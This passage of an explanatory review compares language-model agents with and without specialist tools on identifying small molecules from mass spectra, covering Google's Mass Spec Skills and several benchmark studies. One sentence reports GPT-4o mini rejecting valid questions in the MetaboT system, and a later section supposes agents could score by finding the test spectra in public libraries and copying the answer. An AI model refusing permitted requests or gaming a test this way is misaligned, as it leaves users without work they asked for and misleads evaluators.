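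The best candidate always gets a relative score of 1.00, even if the right structure is missing from the list, so the score is not a probability. Many isomers also tie. For example, moving paracetamol's hydroxyl group one position along the ring gives an isomer that needs the same cuts and gets the same score. *LipidFrag* reported such ties among fats that differ only in the position of a double bond, and gave the correct structure the worst rank among those that tied.

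Cutting bonds also fails when the atoms rearrange before the ion breaks, because the fragment is then not a piece of the original structure. *Computational mass spectrometry for small molecules* notes that programmers usually have to add these rearrangements one by one, and add only a few important ones.

Other programs predict a complete spectrum, with intensities, and compare it with the measurement. *FraGNNet* presents a neural network of this kind and reports that many earlier models had trouble with mass accuracy or with molecules unlike those they were trained on. CSI:FingerID, which works with SIRIUS, goes in the opposite direction by predicting the molecule's structural features from the fragmentation tree and then looking for database entries with those features.

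Evidence from outside the spectrum can help settle a close ranking. In *MetFrag relaunched*, Ruttkies, Schymanski and colleagues (2016) added information from PubChem and ChemSpider, another chemical database, on the references and patents that mention each candidate. This tends to favour the right answer when the unknown is a common substance, but it canusher in the wrong one when the unknown is rare. For example, paracetamol would rank above methyl anthranilate on this information alone.

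Ranking candidates by retention time is less biased against obscure molecules. *AI redefines mass spectrometry chemicals identification* explains that the user can give MetFrag the retention times of some known compounds. The program then estimates when each candidate should leave the column and penalises those whose estimates don't match the measured time. Methyl anthranilate is oilier than paracetamol, so it should come out later on the usual type of column.

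### Writing the report

Finally, the agent gathers the results into a report, which according to IT之家 presents the full chain of evidence for a chemist to review. If a molecule isn't in any database, the agent can't confirm its structure, but it still gives a predicted formula, peak labels and a detailed table of annotations.

In the example, a good report would rank paracetamol first, list the isomers that tie with it, and state that the evidence is a simulated fragmentation, not a match with a reference spectrum. It would also flag the small peak at 120.0444. Paracetamol could produce this peak only by losing two separate pieces, which is unlikely, so the sample may also contain methyl anthranilate. Setting the instrument to select a narrower m/z band would not have excluded the second compound, because both precursors have the same m/z.

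A careless report would omit that peak or present a relative score of 1.00 as "100% confidence". A language model writes the text, so the chemist should check it against the numbers the scripts returned. That is quicker than repeating the analysis, but a laboratory with thousands of spectra could check only some of them.

### Fixed code and the model's decisions

*Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of a related Google release for drug design, describes how that release divides the work. The language model handles the order of the steps and the scientific reasoning, while conventional chemistry programs such as RDKit do the molecular calculations. IT之家 describes a similar combination in Mass Spec Skills, of Gemini's chemical reasoning with established tools. For the steps above, the division would normally look like this:

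| Step | Fixed code | Decisions for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Reads the file, filters and scales the peaks | Where to set the noise threshold |
| Library search | Computes similarity scores | Which libraries to search, and whether a match is good enough |
| Formula | Lists formulas and their errors in ppm | Which elements and charge carriers to allow |
| Candidates | Queries the database and merges duplicates | Whether to widen the search |
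| Fragments | Cuts bonds and computes scores | What to make of ties and poorly explained peaks |
| Report | Fills in tables of peaks and scores | What to conclude, and how firmly |

A script run with the same settings gives the same result every time, so a chemist can check it by rerunning the script. The model's decisions, including which settings to use, can change from one attempt to the next. With the wrong settings, a correct script can return a precise but wrong answer, as in the sodium example.

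A skill's files are meant to make those decisions more reliable. The main file, SKILL.md, has a short structured header followed by detailed instructions in prose. Google's own file for mass spectrometry may look different, but the opening of *Matchms*, a skill from another developer, K-Dense AI, shows what such a file can contain. It states what the package is for and lists jobs the agent should not use it for. It also gives the exact version, 0.33.1, and warns that older tutorials can contain function names that no longer exist. This warning helps language models in particular, because a model that learned from those tutorials is likely to write the old names and then use tokens finding out why its code fails.

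Different skills' helper scripts can share code. For instance, skills import Google DeepMind's Python package *Science Skills Common* for jobs such as sending web requests, so developers don't have to rewrite that code for each database.

According to Google DeepMind's *science-skills* page, the first time someone uses a science skill, the agent asks for permission to install uv, a program that fetches the software the scripts need. Some skills also require an access key for an outside service. Users can write their own skills, and Google advises keeping these outside the plug-in's folder because an update would overwrite any stored there. A laboratory could, for example, add a skill that searches its private library of reference spectra.

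### The release and who can use it

When Google introduced its Science Skills in May 2026, Kohli and Matias described them as a bundle that draws on more than 30 life science databases and tools, such as UniProt for proteins and the AlphaFold Database for their predicted shapes. More specialised sets followed in the autumn. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented the skills for drug design on 3 November, and Mass Spec Skills came out three weeks later. On 1 December, *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) presented two more skills for scientific literature, one that curates datasets and one that checks citations.

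Individuals can install the Mass Spec Skills plug-in, and companies can use it by signing in with their Google Cloud credentials. It is less clear whether outsiders can read the files. Google publishes its general science skills under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to inspect and change them. But *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시* found on 4 November that the new RDKit-based skills were not in the public collection. Mass Spec Skills may not be public either, since building on open-source tools doesn't oblige Google to publish the instructions and scripts it wrote around them. A chemist who installs the plug-in can at least ask the agent which programs it ran and with what settings.

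## The case that language models need specialist tools to read spectra

Google attributes the low model-only scores to three tasks that a language model can't do by itself, which 杨 lists as calculating exact masses, searching collections of millions of compounds, and simulating how bonds break. 杨 also presents the scores of under 4% as proof that the models can't reliably work out a structure from a list of peaks.

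Exact masses are difficult for a language model because it writes the answer to a subtraction a few digits at a time instead of running a calculation. An error of 0.01 is enough to confuse carbon monoxide with molecular nitrogen. A spectrum with 50 peaks also has 1,225 differences between pairs of peaks, and nobody knows in advance which will be informative.

A search is even harder to do from memory. At 15 tokens per structure, listing PubChem's 44,374 isomers of C₁₂H₁₈N₂O₂ would take about 670,000 tokens, and a model could include only the structures it remembered. Simulating the fragments of every candidate would take even longer. A molecule with 16 breakable bonds can lose one in 16 ways and two in 120, which makes about six million cases for the whole list.

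Ordinary software does all of this quickly and gets the arithmetic right, but some researchers have tried it with language models. *General Intelligence-based Fragmentation (GIF)* (Martin and Hassoun, 2025) guides general-purpose models through simulated fragmentation with structured prompts and repeated refinement, and trains them further before testing how well they predict intensities. Others have added outside help, as Google did. *Boosting LLM's Molecular Structure Elucidation with Knowledge Enhanced Tree Search Reasoning* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the models' failures mostly to a lack of specialist chemical knowledge. It adds a database of molecular substructures, and a separate scoring program because the models judge their own answers poorly.

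Google's argument is plausible, but the company added all the tools at once, so its test can't show which of the three jobs the models fail at.

### Reasoning without tools

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models fail only because nobody has told them how to proceed. In *How well can off-the-shelf LLMs elucidate molecular structures from mass spectra*, they used chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its intermediate steps before it answers. Their prompt included the molecular formula and followed a chemist's routine: count the rings and double bonds, find the main peaks, work out the neutral losses, join the fragments, and write down a structure.

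The spectra came from MassSpecGym, a public benchmark with more than 231,000 spectra of about 29,000 molecules. Wang and colleagues tested four older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. None named any molecule correctly, even with ten guesses per spectrum. DiffMS, a much smaller network trained on spectra, got 2.3% right with its first guess and 4.25% with ten.

The paper includes a sample answer for a small molecule with the formula C₄H₁₁N. The model correctly calculates that the molecule has no rings or double bonds and identifies the tallest peak as the fragment left after it loses ammonia. But only five of the model's ten proposed structures are distinct molecules with the right formula. Three are repeats, and two have a fifth carbon atom. The reasoning mentions diethylamine, but the list contains diethylmethylamine. Wang and colleagues found contradictions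 between the reasoning and the final structure in 73% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

Some of the paper's other numbers are hard to believe. For all four models, at most 0.02% of the proposed structures reportedly had the formula stated in the prompt, yet eight of the ten structures in the sample answer have it. The smaller Llama model reportedly got the number of rings and double bonds right in 4.2% of cases, but only 1.4% of its answers could be read as molecules. A scoring error, such as comparing answers with the wrong molecules, could produce figures like these and would also produce zero exact matches, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks.

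Training a language model on spectra is an alternative to tools, but it hasn't solved the problem either. In *SpectraLLM*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general-purpose model on several kinds of spectra. On MassSpecGym, nearly all the model's answers were valid molecules, but their average Tanimoto similarity to the right ones was only 0.15. Tanimoto similarity is the share of structural features that two molecules have in common, from 0 to 1. DiffMS scored 0.16 in the same comparison.

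### Adding one tool at a time

An experiment by Asher and colleagues comes closer to separating Google's three jobs. An earlier Claude model had solved a set of NMR problems without tools, and they wanted to know whether a language model could do the same with tandem mass spectra. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the same 100 spectra several times, adding one tool each time.

The compounds come from the test portion of MassSpecGym. Half are well documented. Each of these has a common name, an entry in the subject vocabulary of PubMed (the main index of biomedical literature), and at least 100 linked papers there. The other half are undocumented, with no linked papers, no subject entry, and only a systematic name that spells out the structure. A model has probably read about the documented compounds in training, but probably not the others. Molecules without literature are quite normal.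 Of the 2,982 test compounds the team found in PubChem, 1,290 had no linked papers, and only 268 had 100 or more.

Easier spectra in one half could explain a difference between the halves. Asher and colleagues therefore drew 50 undocumented compounds at random and paired each with a documented one whose spectrum had a similar precursor m/z and number of peaks. Most pairs also shared an instrument type and a charge carrier.

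For each spectrum, Opus 5 received the peaks, the precursor m/z and the molecular formula, and returned five structures in order of preference. It had no reference library or chemical database, so this was de novo identification. It also couldn't run code or go online. The researchers then added three kinds of tool:

- **Formula annotation** lists the combinations of atoms that could make up each peak, which takes over much of the exact-mass arithmetic.
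- **Spectrum prediction** calculates the spectrum that a proposed structure should give. This does the same job as simulated bond breaking.
- **Structure generation** uses a neural network trained on spectra to propose candidate structures. The team tried two public generators, FRIGID and MS-GPT, and LSM-GEN, which belongs to their employer, Matterworks.

The generators take the place of the database search in Google's skills.

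| Tools available to Opus 5 | Top-1, documented | Top-1, undocumented | Top-1, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 2% | 27% |
| Annotation | 62% | 2% | 32% |
| Annotation and prediction | 56% | 2% | 29% |
| Both, plus FRIGID | 68% | 12% | 40% |
| Both, plus MS-GPT | 86% | 26% | 56% |
| Both, plus LSM-GEN | 80% | 38% | 59% |

These results support Google's conclusion, but only one of the three reasons it gives. With annotation, the model no longer had to assign formulas to peaks, but its score on undocumented compounds stayed at one out of 50. Prediction didn't raise that score either, and the model identified three fewer documented compounds with it. The score improved when a tool supplied candidates.

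Annotation and prediction may still help once there are candidates to compare. Every run with a generator also included annotation and prediction tools, so we don't know how well the agent would have done with a generator alone. The LSM-GEN run used Matterworks' own annotation program instead of the public one, so it changed two things at once.

### Recognising a compound or deriving it

Asher and colleagues call unaided language models "retrieval engines". On this view, Opus 5 recognises compounds it has read about rather than deriving their structures from the peaks. It correctly identified 26 of the 50 documented compounds but only one of the undocumented ones, although the two groups' spectra were closely matched.

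The undocumented spectra contained usable information, since MS-GPT and LSM-GEN, each working alone, identified 18% and 32% of these compounds. Both models and FRIGID did better on the documented half, but only by a factor of roughly two to four, probably because their training data contained closer relatives of the documented compounds. For Opus 5 the factor was 26, but this ratio is unreliable because it depends on a single success among 50 undocumented compounds. The Wilson interval for that success rate is 0.4% to 10.5%, so the true factor could be as low as five.

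There is also evidence that the model had seen some of the spectra. PubChem lists the five tallest peaks of a measured spectrum for 31 of the 100 compounds. Opus 5 alone identified 61% of these compounds and 12% of the other 69. The generators did about equally well on both groups or slightly worse on the 31, so easier spectra don't explain the gap. Among documented compounds, Opus 5 identified 72% of those with listed peaks and 32% of those without. It follows from these percentages that it identified one of the six undocumented compounds with listed peaks and none of the 44 without.

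Five peaks on a web page can't be the whole explanation, because 32% is still far above zero. Papers about the compounds probably account for much of the rest.

Opus 5 used up its allowance of 64,000 output tokens on 54% of the undocumented spectra before reaching an answer, and the researchers then had it answer from the analysis it had already done. On the other 23 spectra, it reached an answer within the allowance but got at most one right. A larger allowance might have helped a little, but the shortage of tokens wasn't the main problem.

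### Choosing among candidates

Opus 5 was much better at choosing structures than at proposing them. When the generator's list contained the right structure for a documented compound, the agent put it first 93% to 97% of the time. For undocumented compounds the range was 67% to 95%. The numbers behind those percentages are small, as these counts out of 50 undocumented compounds show:

| Generator | Right structure on its list | Generator alone puts it first | Agent puts it first |
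|---|---|---|---|
| FRIGID | 6 | 3 | 6, including 2 not on the list |
| MS-GPT | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| LSM-GEN | 20 | 16 | 19 |

The agent is unlikely to have chosen well from memory, because nobody has written about these compounds. It seems to have compared the candidates with the peaks and reasoned about the fit, which is a point in favour of language models. Its good choices also suggest that the poor self-assessment described by Zhuang and colleagues is less of a problem for a newer model with tools to check its answers.

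The improvement over the generators is less certain for undocumented compounds than the paper's abstract suggests. The agent got three more compounds right than FRIGID alone, four more than MS-GPT and three more than LSM-GEN. Even if the agent never lost a compound that the generator had right, a difference of four would arise by chance one time in eight. All three differences favor the agent, but a larger test could shrink them.

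The improvement is much clearer for documented compounds. The agent scored 86% with MS-GPT, against 48% for MS-GPT alone. Of the agent's 43 correct structures, 15 weren't on MS-GPT's list, and Opus 5 had presumably recalled them. Opus 5's memory and MS-GPT covered different compounds, and the agent could use both.

With undocumented compounds, the agent had little beyond the list. Perfect ranking would have raised its score with LSM-GEN only from 38% to 40%, and with MS-GPT from 26% to 36%. Across all the experiments, in at most 14% of errors, the agent had the right structure but ranked it too low. In nearly all the other errors, neither the agent nor its tools had proposed the right structure.

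Asher and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on the specialist tools, not the language model. The evidence supports them on ranking, because so little is left to gain there. But they tested only one language model, so they can't rule out that a stronger one would propose better structures itself.

### The cost of an identification

The researchers also worked out what each set-up costs, using list prices for the model's tokens and for the computers that run the tools. The figures are upper bounds, in US dollars:

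| Set-up | Top-1, all 100 | Cost per spectrum | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | 27% | 1.27 | 4.70 |
| MS-GPT alone | 33% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| LSM-GEN alone | 46% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Agent with MS-GPT | 56% | 1.15 | 2.05 |
| Agent with LSM-GEN | 59% | 1.26 | 2.14 |

Opus 5 alone is both the most expensive set-up in the table and the least accurate. Without a generator, it uses its tokens to list structures from memory and reject them. Adding one typically lets it answer after three tool calls and cuts the tokens it generates by about a quarter. Google's token savings follow the same pattern.

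However, the agent costs about twenty times as much per correct answer as a generator alone. For 100 spectra, LSM-GEN alone finds 46 structures for about $5 and the agent finds 59 for $126, so each of the 13 extra structures costs around $9. That is cheap to identify a suspected toxin in drinking water, but a study with 5,000 spectra would cost about $6,300 with the agent, compared with $230 with the generator.

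Asher and colleagues instead recommend that a laboratory first try library matching and database retrieval, then pass most of the remaining spectra to a generator, and use the agent only for the few that matter most.

### Reasons for caution

Everyone who wrote the study works for Matterworks and owns shares in it. The company builds the kind of tools the paper finds necessary, and its generator scored best on undocumented compounds. Matterworks hasn't disclosed how the generator works, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

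The main finding doesn't depend on LSM-GEN, though. Adding the public MS-GPT raised the score on undocumented compounds from 2% to 26%. It's unclear whether LSM-GEN is better, because the 38% score with it is only six compounds higher than the 26% with MS-GPT, and the Wilson intervals overlap widely (26%–52% and 16%–40%). One point in LSM-GEN's favour is that Matterworks trained its structure-writing component without any close relatives of the test molecules, while MS-GPT started from a network whose training data may have included the test molecules themselves.

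The prompts also differed. In the runs with tools, the researchers told the agent to write down its own candidates first and to name the compound if it could. This encourages recall and may explain some of the rise from 52% to 62% on documented compounds. The median collision energy was also higher for documented compounds (45 electronvolts) than for the others (30).

Opus 5 also couldn't write and run its own programs, so the study compares specialist tools with no tools and doesn't test how well a model would do with a general programming environment.

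### A likely explanation for Gemini's score

Gemini's scores of under 4% are close to Opus 5's 2% on undocumented compounds. Enamine makes its REAL compounds to order, so most have probably never appeared in a paper and have only systematic names. If so, Gemini had almost nothing to recall. This is an inference, since no published source gives the number of papers about Google's 100 compounds. EconoTimes reports that all 100 had PubChem entries, but so did Asher and colleagues' undocumented compounds.

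The same explanation would account for why the frontier models showed no visible advantage when tested without tools. A larger model usually retains more of its training data than a lightweight one, but that doesn't help with compounds absent from both models' training data.

The two tests differ in several ways, however:

| | Asher and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 5 | Three Gemini models |
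| Compounds | 50 documented, 50 undocumented | 100 from a made-to-order catalogue |
| Molecular formula | Given | Not reported |
| Precursor m/z | Given | Not reported |
| Spectra left out | Fewer than four fragment peaks | Too few useful fragments, threshold not reported |
| Answers | Five ranked structures | Three attempts |
| Limit | 64,000 output tokens per turn | One hour per attempt |
| Stereochemistry | Ignored | Not reported |
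| Source of candidates | Structure generators and the model's memory | Library and database searches, with internet access |

The number of answers probably matters little. Opus 5's score on undocumented compounds was still 2% when any of its five structures could count.

If Gemini had to work out the whole molecule's formula from the peaks, it may have failed at that step, and Google's point about exact masses would be stronger than Asher and colleagues' results suggest. Their annotation tool helped only with the formulas of the fragments, and they gave Opus 5 the formula of the whole molecule in every run.

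Google could test whether Gemini alone scored so low because the Enamine compounds are obscure by giving it 100 well-documented compounds with the same prompt. A score near 50% would mean that obscurity mostly explains the original result, and that Gemini alone would do far better on common drugs in a blood sample. If the score stayed under 4%, there would have to be another cause, such as a missing formula.

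## The case that strong models need fewer tools

Another view is that tools make up for weaknesses that better models outgrow. A model that knows enough chemistry can interpret a spectrum by itself, and one that programs well can put together whatever software it still needs. Work on NMR gives some support to the claim about chemistry, and Google's results in the internet-only condition support the claim about programming.

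### Structures from NMR data

In *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (2026), Kamber, a chemist at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude Opus 4.7 on fifteen structure problems without tools. Kamber took the compounds from recent synthetic chemistry preprints and fixed the list before running the model. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026), the preprints came out after the models' training data ended, so Opus 4.7 could not have memorized the published answers.

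Each problem gave the molecular formula and the hydrogen and carbon peaks of the NMR spectrum. The model had three attempts at each problem and could propose up to three ranked structures per attempt. Stereochemistry didn't count.

| Problems | Extra information | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 simpler molecules | None | 24 of 24 |
| 7 denser molecules | Structure of the starting material | 18 of 21 |

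Opus 4.7 found every structure on at least two of its three attempts. But the extra information reveals part of the answer, because much of a starting material's skeleton usually survives the reaction. Chemists have that information when they check the product of a planned reaction, but not when they try to identify an unknown compound from a blood sample. Anthropic notes that without it, the model could loop through its reasoning on the densest targets and never settle on a structure.

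The result without hints therefore rests on eight compounds. Eight out of eight gives a Wilson interval of 68% to 100%, and even that overstates the precision, because some of the compounds are closely related.

### Why NMR is easier to work backwards from

An NMR instrument puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies at which the nuclei of certain atoms respond. Each chemically distinct hydrogen or carbon gives its own signal. The signal's position, called the chemical shift, depends mostly on the atoms a few bonds away. Chemists give it in ppm of the instrument's radio frequency, which is unrelated to the ppm used for mass errors.

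Paracetamol and methyl anthranilate, the isomers from the earlier example, are easy to tell apart this way. Both have eight carbon atoms, but methyl anthranilate gives eight carbon signals and paracetamol only six, because two pairs of carbons in its symmetrical ring give the same signal. Their methyl signals also differ, appearing at about 24 ppm in paracetamol, where the methyl group is attached to carbon, and at about 52 ppm in methyl anthranilate, where it is attached to oxygen.

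Asher and colleagues point out that the effects of neighbouring groups also roughly add up. A carbon in a plain benzene ring appears at about 128.5 ppm. A hydroxyl group on the next carbon lowers that by about 13 ppm, and paracetamol's nitrogen group, two positions away, hardly changes it. The sum for this carbon in paracetamol is about 116 ppm, and the measured value is about 115. A model that has learned these rules can build a structure piece by piece and check each piece against its signal.

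A fragment's mass gives the total mass of a group of atoms but not how they are connected. This difference probably explains why the NMR result doesn't carry over to tandem mass spectra. Claude Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and also received the molecular formula, yet without tools it identified only one of Asher and colleagues' 50 undocumented compounds.

NMR itself offers better evidence that a strong model can replace a tool. Kamber also tested the easier direction, predicting spectra from 20 known structures. Opus 4.7's predicted carbon shifts were off by 1.37 ppm on average, against 1.48 ppm for MestReNova, a program many chemists use for this. Weaker Claude models did worse. For one difficult group of hydrogens, which actually appear between 6.8 and 7.9 ppm, Opus 4.7's predictions were slightly too low, while Sonnet 4.6's were between 10 and 13 ppm. Chemists would still want the dedicated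 program if they were using Sonnet 4.6, but often not with Opus 4.7.

### What an agent can do with only the internet

In Google's internet-only condition, Argon and Carbon were right on roughly 67% to 75% of attempts, and Flash on under 25%. All three had scored under 4% without internet access, so they needed outside resources, but nobody had prepared those resources for them.

The press reports don't describe what the agents did online. Google presents Antigravity as a platform for software development, so its agents can normally write and run code, which would let them do most of what the skills do. An agent could write a script that fetches MoNA's reference spectra for the right mass and compares them with the new spectrum using cosine similarity, which takes only a few lines of code. If nothing matched, it could query PubChem and install a free program such as MetFrag to rank the candidates.

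Some of the ready-made tools add little in principle. For example, Google DeepMind's *pubchem-database* (2026) wraps PubChem's existing query service in a Python script that handles the service's complicated replies and keeps the agent within PubChem's terms of use. A good programmer could write something similar, but the skill saves the agent that work and the mistakes that come with it.

Small differences in reliability per step could explain the large gap between Flash and the frontier models. Suppose an identification takes ten steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish correctly in 74% of attempts, because 0.97¹⁰ is 0.74. At 87% per step, the figure would be 25%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but a script that does all ten steps in one command still helps the less reliable model much more.

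The internet-only results support the narrower claim that Argon and Carbon needed fewer ready-made tools than Flash. Both models needed databases and calculations no less than Flash did, and they still failed on a quarter to a third of attempts. Their scores might have been higher with unrestricted access.

### When tools help and when they get in the way

Researchers had already found that tools can make a good model worse. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 tools, including a PubChem search, a Python interpreter and programs that predict reactions. These are percentages of correct answers on some of their tasks:

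| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a molecule's systematic name | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Propose starting materials for a product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| School and college questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

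The tools greatly improved scores on the specialised tasks in the top half of the table, but on exam-style questions they lowered the score in five of six comparisons. Some of those losses could be noise, because the exam sets were small, with 70 school and college questions and 93 at graduate level. A chemist reviewed the mistakes GPT-4o made with tools and attributed over 90% of those on the school and college questions to reasoning errors. The agent's method was usually sound, but it made a mistake in carrying it out. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and reading their output distracts the model, and that a wrong output can override correct information from its training.

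Later comparisons mostly agree that a model gains little from tools on tasks it can already do. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) found that tools consistently helped GPT-4o mini, while the stronger GPT-5 mini gained less and sometimes lost accuracy when the tools were poor. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found few problems that agents working with both images and text could solve only with tools. Many of the agents' tool calls just confirmed an answer they already had.

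Strong models may need fewer tools for synthesis planning too. In *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026), three Claude models planned routes to four complex molecules with no internet access or reaction databases, only local code such as RDKit. All twelve runs produced a complete route, and two of the three professors who judged the routes compared the work to that of a beginning graduate student. No model repeated the task with databases, so the test doesn't show how much databases would have helped.

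Reading tandem mass spectra is different because all three Gemini models scored under 4% without tools, so using tools could hardly lower their scores. On tasks like this, strong models seem to gain more from tools than weak ones do.

The clearest evidence comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, who tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks with and without 75 specialist tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.13 and 0.24 without tools and between 0.30 and 0.55 with them. The two weakest models gained about 0.15 and the two strongest more than 0.30, so the tools widened the gap between them. On the 150 problems in which the agent has to work out a structure from NMR, infrared or mass spectra, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.59 even with tools.

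Tools can also fail if the model running them is too weak. *MetaboT* (Bekbergenova, Pradi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns questions about plant compounds into queries for a database of mass spectrometry results. With GPT-4o, the system wrote 83.7% of the queries correctly, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4o working alone in a single step. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the same system got only 12.2% right. Much of the drop came from GPT-4o mini rejecting valid questions before they reached the rest of the system, and it got none of the 11 simplest questions right.

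The 8.2% is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks. A correct query must contain the database's exact identifiers, such as the catalogue number for a plant species. GPT-4o alone received a description of the database but had to recall those identifiers, while the full system could look them up and made five to eight model calls per question. Bekbergenova and colleagues also wrote the reference queries by correcting the system's own drafts, which may have favoured it. All of these scores date from November 2024 and show how two older models used tools, so they aren't enough to determine what current models need. But *SciLENS* (2026) reports a similar failure in literature research, where a small model often misread the output of its search tools or couldn't link several searches together.

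The kind of help the tools provide also matters. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested agents on writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Taking away the textbook made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of 341 problems with it and 200 without it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 136 to 133. But when two models lost everything except the ability to read and edit files, each solved only one of 72 problems. The models had already learned most of what was in the book, but they still needed tools to search for existing results and run their proofs.

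Something similar may apply to mass spectra. A frontier model's training data probably includes explanations of how chemists interpret them, so a skill's written instructions may help Argon and Carbon less than its databases and programs do.

### Why the three models tied

With the skills, Flash caught up with Argon and Carbon at about 97%. This tie needs explaining because stronger models usually make better use of the same tools, as in *Crucible* and *MetaboT*.

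One explanation is that the skills determine the score. If a script ranks the right structure first, any model that can run the script and copy the answer will score the same. *ChemToolAgent* shows this pattern. With tools, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 70% on naming and at 42% on proposing starting materials. Both scores are well below 100%, so the models didn't tie because the tasks were too easy. The tools' accuracy set the score, and the tools caused over 99% of GPT-4o's errors on the specialised tasks.

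The other explanation is that Google's test is too easy. Suppose any model with the skills can identify 90 of the 100 compounds, and the other ten require judgement. If a frontier model solved eight of those ten and a lightweight model solved six, they would score 98% and 96%. Google's test couldn't reliably detect that difference, even though the lightweight model would make twice as many errors on the hard cases. On a test of 100 spectra as difficult as those ten, the models would score 80% and 60%.

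Both explanations are probably true, since a test is easy for an agent precisely when its scripts can find the answer with little help from the model. But they predict different results on harder spectra. If the skills determine nearly all of the answers, the three models should still tie, at a lower score. If the models tie only because the spectra are easy, Argon and Carbon should pull ahead.

Asher and colleagues' results suggest that models would matter more on harder material, since Opus 5 often picked the right structure when the generator had ranked it too low. On Google's 100 compounds, the tools seem to explain the results better than the models do. The skills probably left Flash few difficult decisions to make. It failed on more than three quarters of attempts when it had to work out its own approach, so it seems unlikely that its judgement matched a frontier model's once it had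 the skills.

### The missing control

Google could check this by running the same scripts in a fixed order without a language model. The program would accept the best library match if its similarity was above a set threshold, and otherwise return the top-ranked database candidate. The team would have to choose the settings using other spectra, because tuning them on the 100 test spectra would inflate the score.

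Other researchers have run controls of this kind, and the language model accounted for part of the performance. Asher and colleagues ran each structure generator alone, and each did worse than the agent that used it. *Enhancing Molecular Structure Elucidation with Reasoning-Capable LLMs* describes a program that identifies molecules from HSQC spectra, NMR measurements that show which hydrogens are attached to which carbons. Adding a language model to reason about the candidates increased the number of correct first choices by 26.4%.

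If the fixed program also identified about 97% of Google's compounds, Gemini would add nothing to accuracy on this test. Gemini would still make the software easier to use, but a laboratory with thousands of similar spectra could run the program alone and pay for Gemini's tokens only on the spectra the program failed to identify.

A score of around 80% would mean that Gemini was correcting about 17 of the program's 20 failures, for example by noticing that an ion carried sodium instead of a proton. Flash would then deserve credit for doing this about as well as the frontier models. At 25%, the scripts would be nearly useless without a model to direct them, and the written instructions would probably be an important part of the skills, because they would be what let a lightweight model direct the scripts so well.

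The program could even do better than the agents. In one *Crucible* task, the agent ranked a structure first, ahead of a candidate with the right formula, even though a tool had reported that the structure's formula was wrong. A fixed rule would have rejected it.

A small difference between the program and an agent would be weak evidence that one is better. Suppose an agent identified 97 compounds and the program 92, and the agent missed none that the program got right. If the two were equally accurate, a lead of five in either direction would arise by chance one time in 16. For a lead of six, the chance would be one in 32.

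## The case that the score measures database lookup

A program without a language model would do well on Google's test if it only had to look up stored answers. There is an argument that the agents, too, did little more than this:

1. Google DeepMind chose only compounds with a PubChem entry, so a search by mass or formula could always bring up the right structure.
2. The spectra came from MoNA, which stores each one next to the identity of its compound.
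3. The skills search public reference libraries, including MoNA.
4. An agent could therefore find the test spectrum itself, read off the answer and never interpret a peak.

The argument that the score measures database lookup comes from research on how tests of this kind go wrong. No named researcher appears to have made it publicly about Google's test. NetEase (网易) came closest, describing the exercise as mainly a test of finding and checking known molecules. The argument also depends on whether Google removed the test spectra from the libraries that the agents searched, a detail missing from the press reports.

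### How much a PubChem entry gives away

A search can return the right structure only if the database contains it. The accuracy of database retrieval is therefore a product of two shares:

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{ranking accuracy}$$

Coverage is the share of spectra whose true structure is among the candidates, and ranking accuracy is how often the software then puts that structure first. Google's selection rule put coverage at or near 100%. If PubChem contained only 60% of the compounds in another sample, an agent that ranked equally well would score about 58% on that sample.

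A database can also lead the software to the right answer when the spectrum can't distinguish between the candidates. Suppose a chemist joins a methylbenzoic acid to benzylamine to make an amide. The methyl group can be at any of three positions on its ring, and all three isomers break into the same two main fragments, at m/z 119.0491 and 91.0542. If the database lists all three, the software has roughly one chance in three of picking the right one. If it lists only the correct one, the software gets the position right with hardly any evidence for it.

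Short candidate lists have the same effect. MassSpecGym, the benchmark from which Asher and colleagues drew their compounds, also has a retrieval task, in which a program ranks up to 256 candidates for each spectrum. Some of those lists contain a single structure, according to *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), and heavier molecules tend to have shorter lists because databases hold fewer structures with the same formula. When there is only one candidate, a program can choose it without interpreting the spectrum. The press reports don't give the number of candidates for Google's compounds.

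### Results from other tests of retrieval

Most programs are much less than 97% accurate at ranking candidates, even when the right structure is on the list. The field's main contest, the Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification (CASMI), ran six times between 2012 and 2022. The organisers hand out spectra and keep the compounds' identities secret until the teams submit their answers. In 2016, the best entries ranked the right structure first for just over 30% of the compounds using the spectrum alone, and for about 70% when they could also use other information about the compounds. According to Fiehn Lab's *CASMI 2022 results*, the organisers of the 2022 round mostly wanted to find out which methods people use and how close the field is to identifying unknown compounds.

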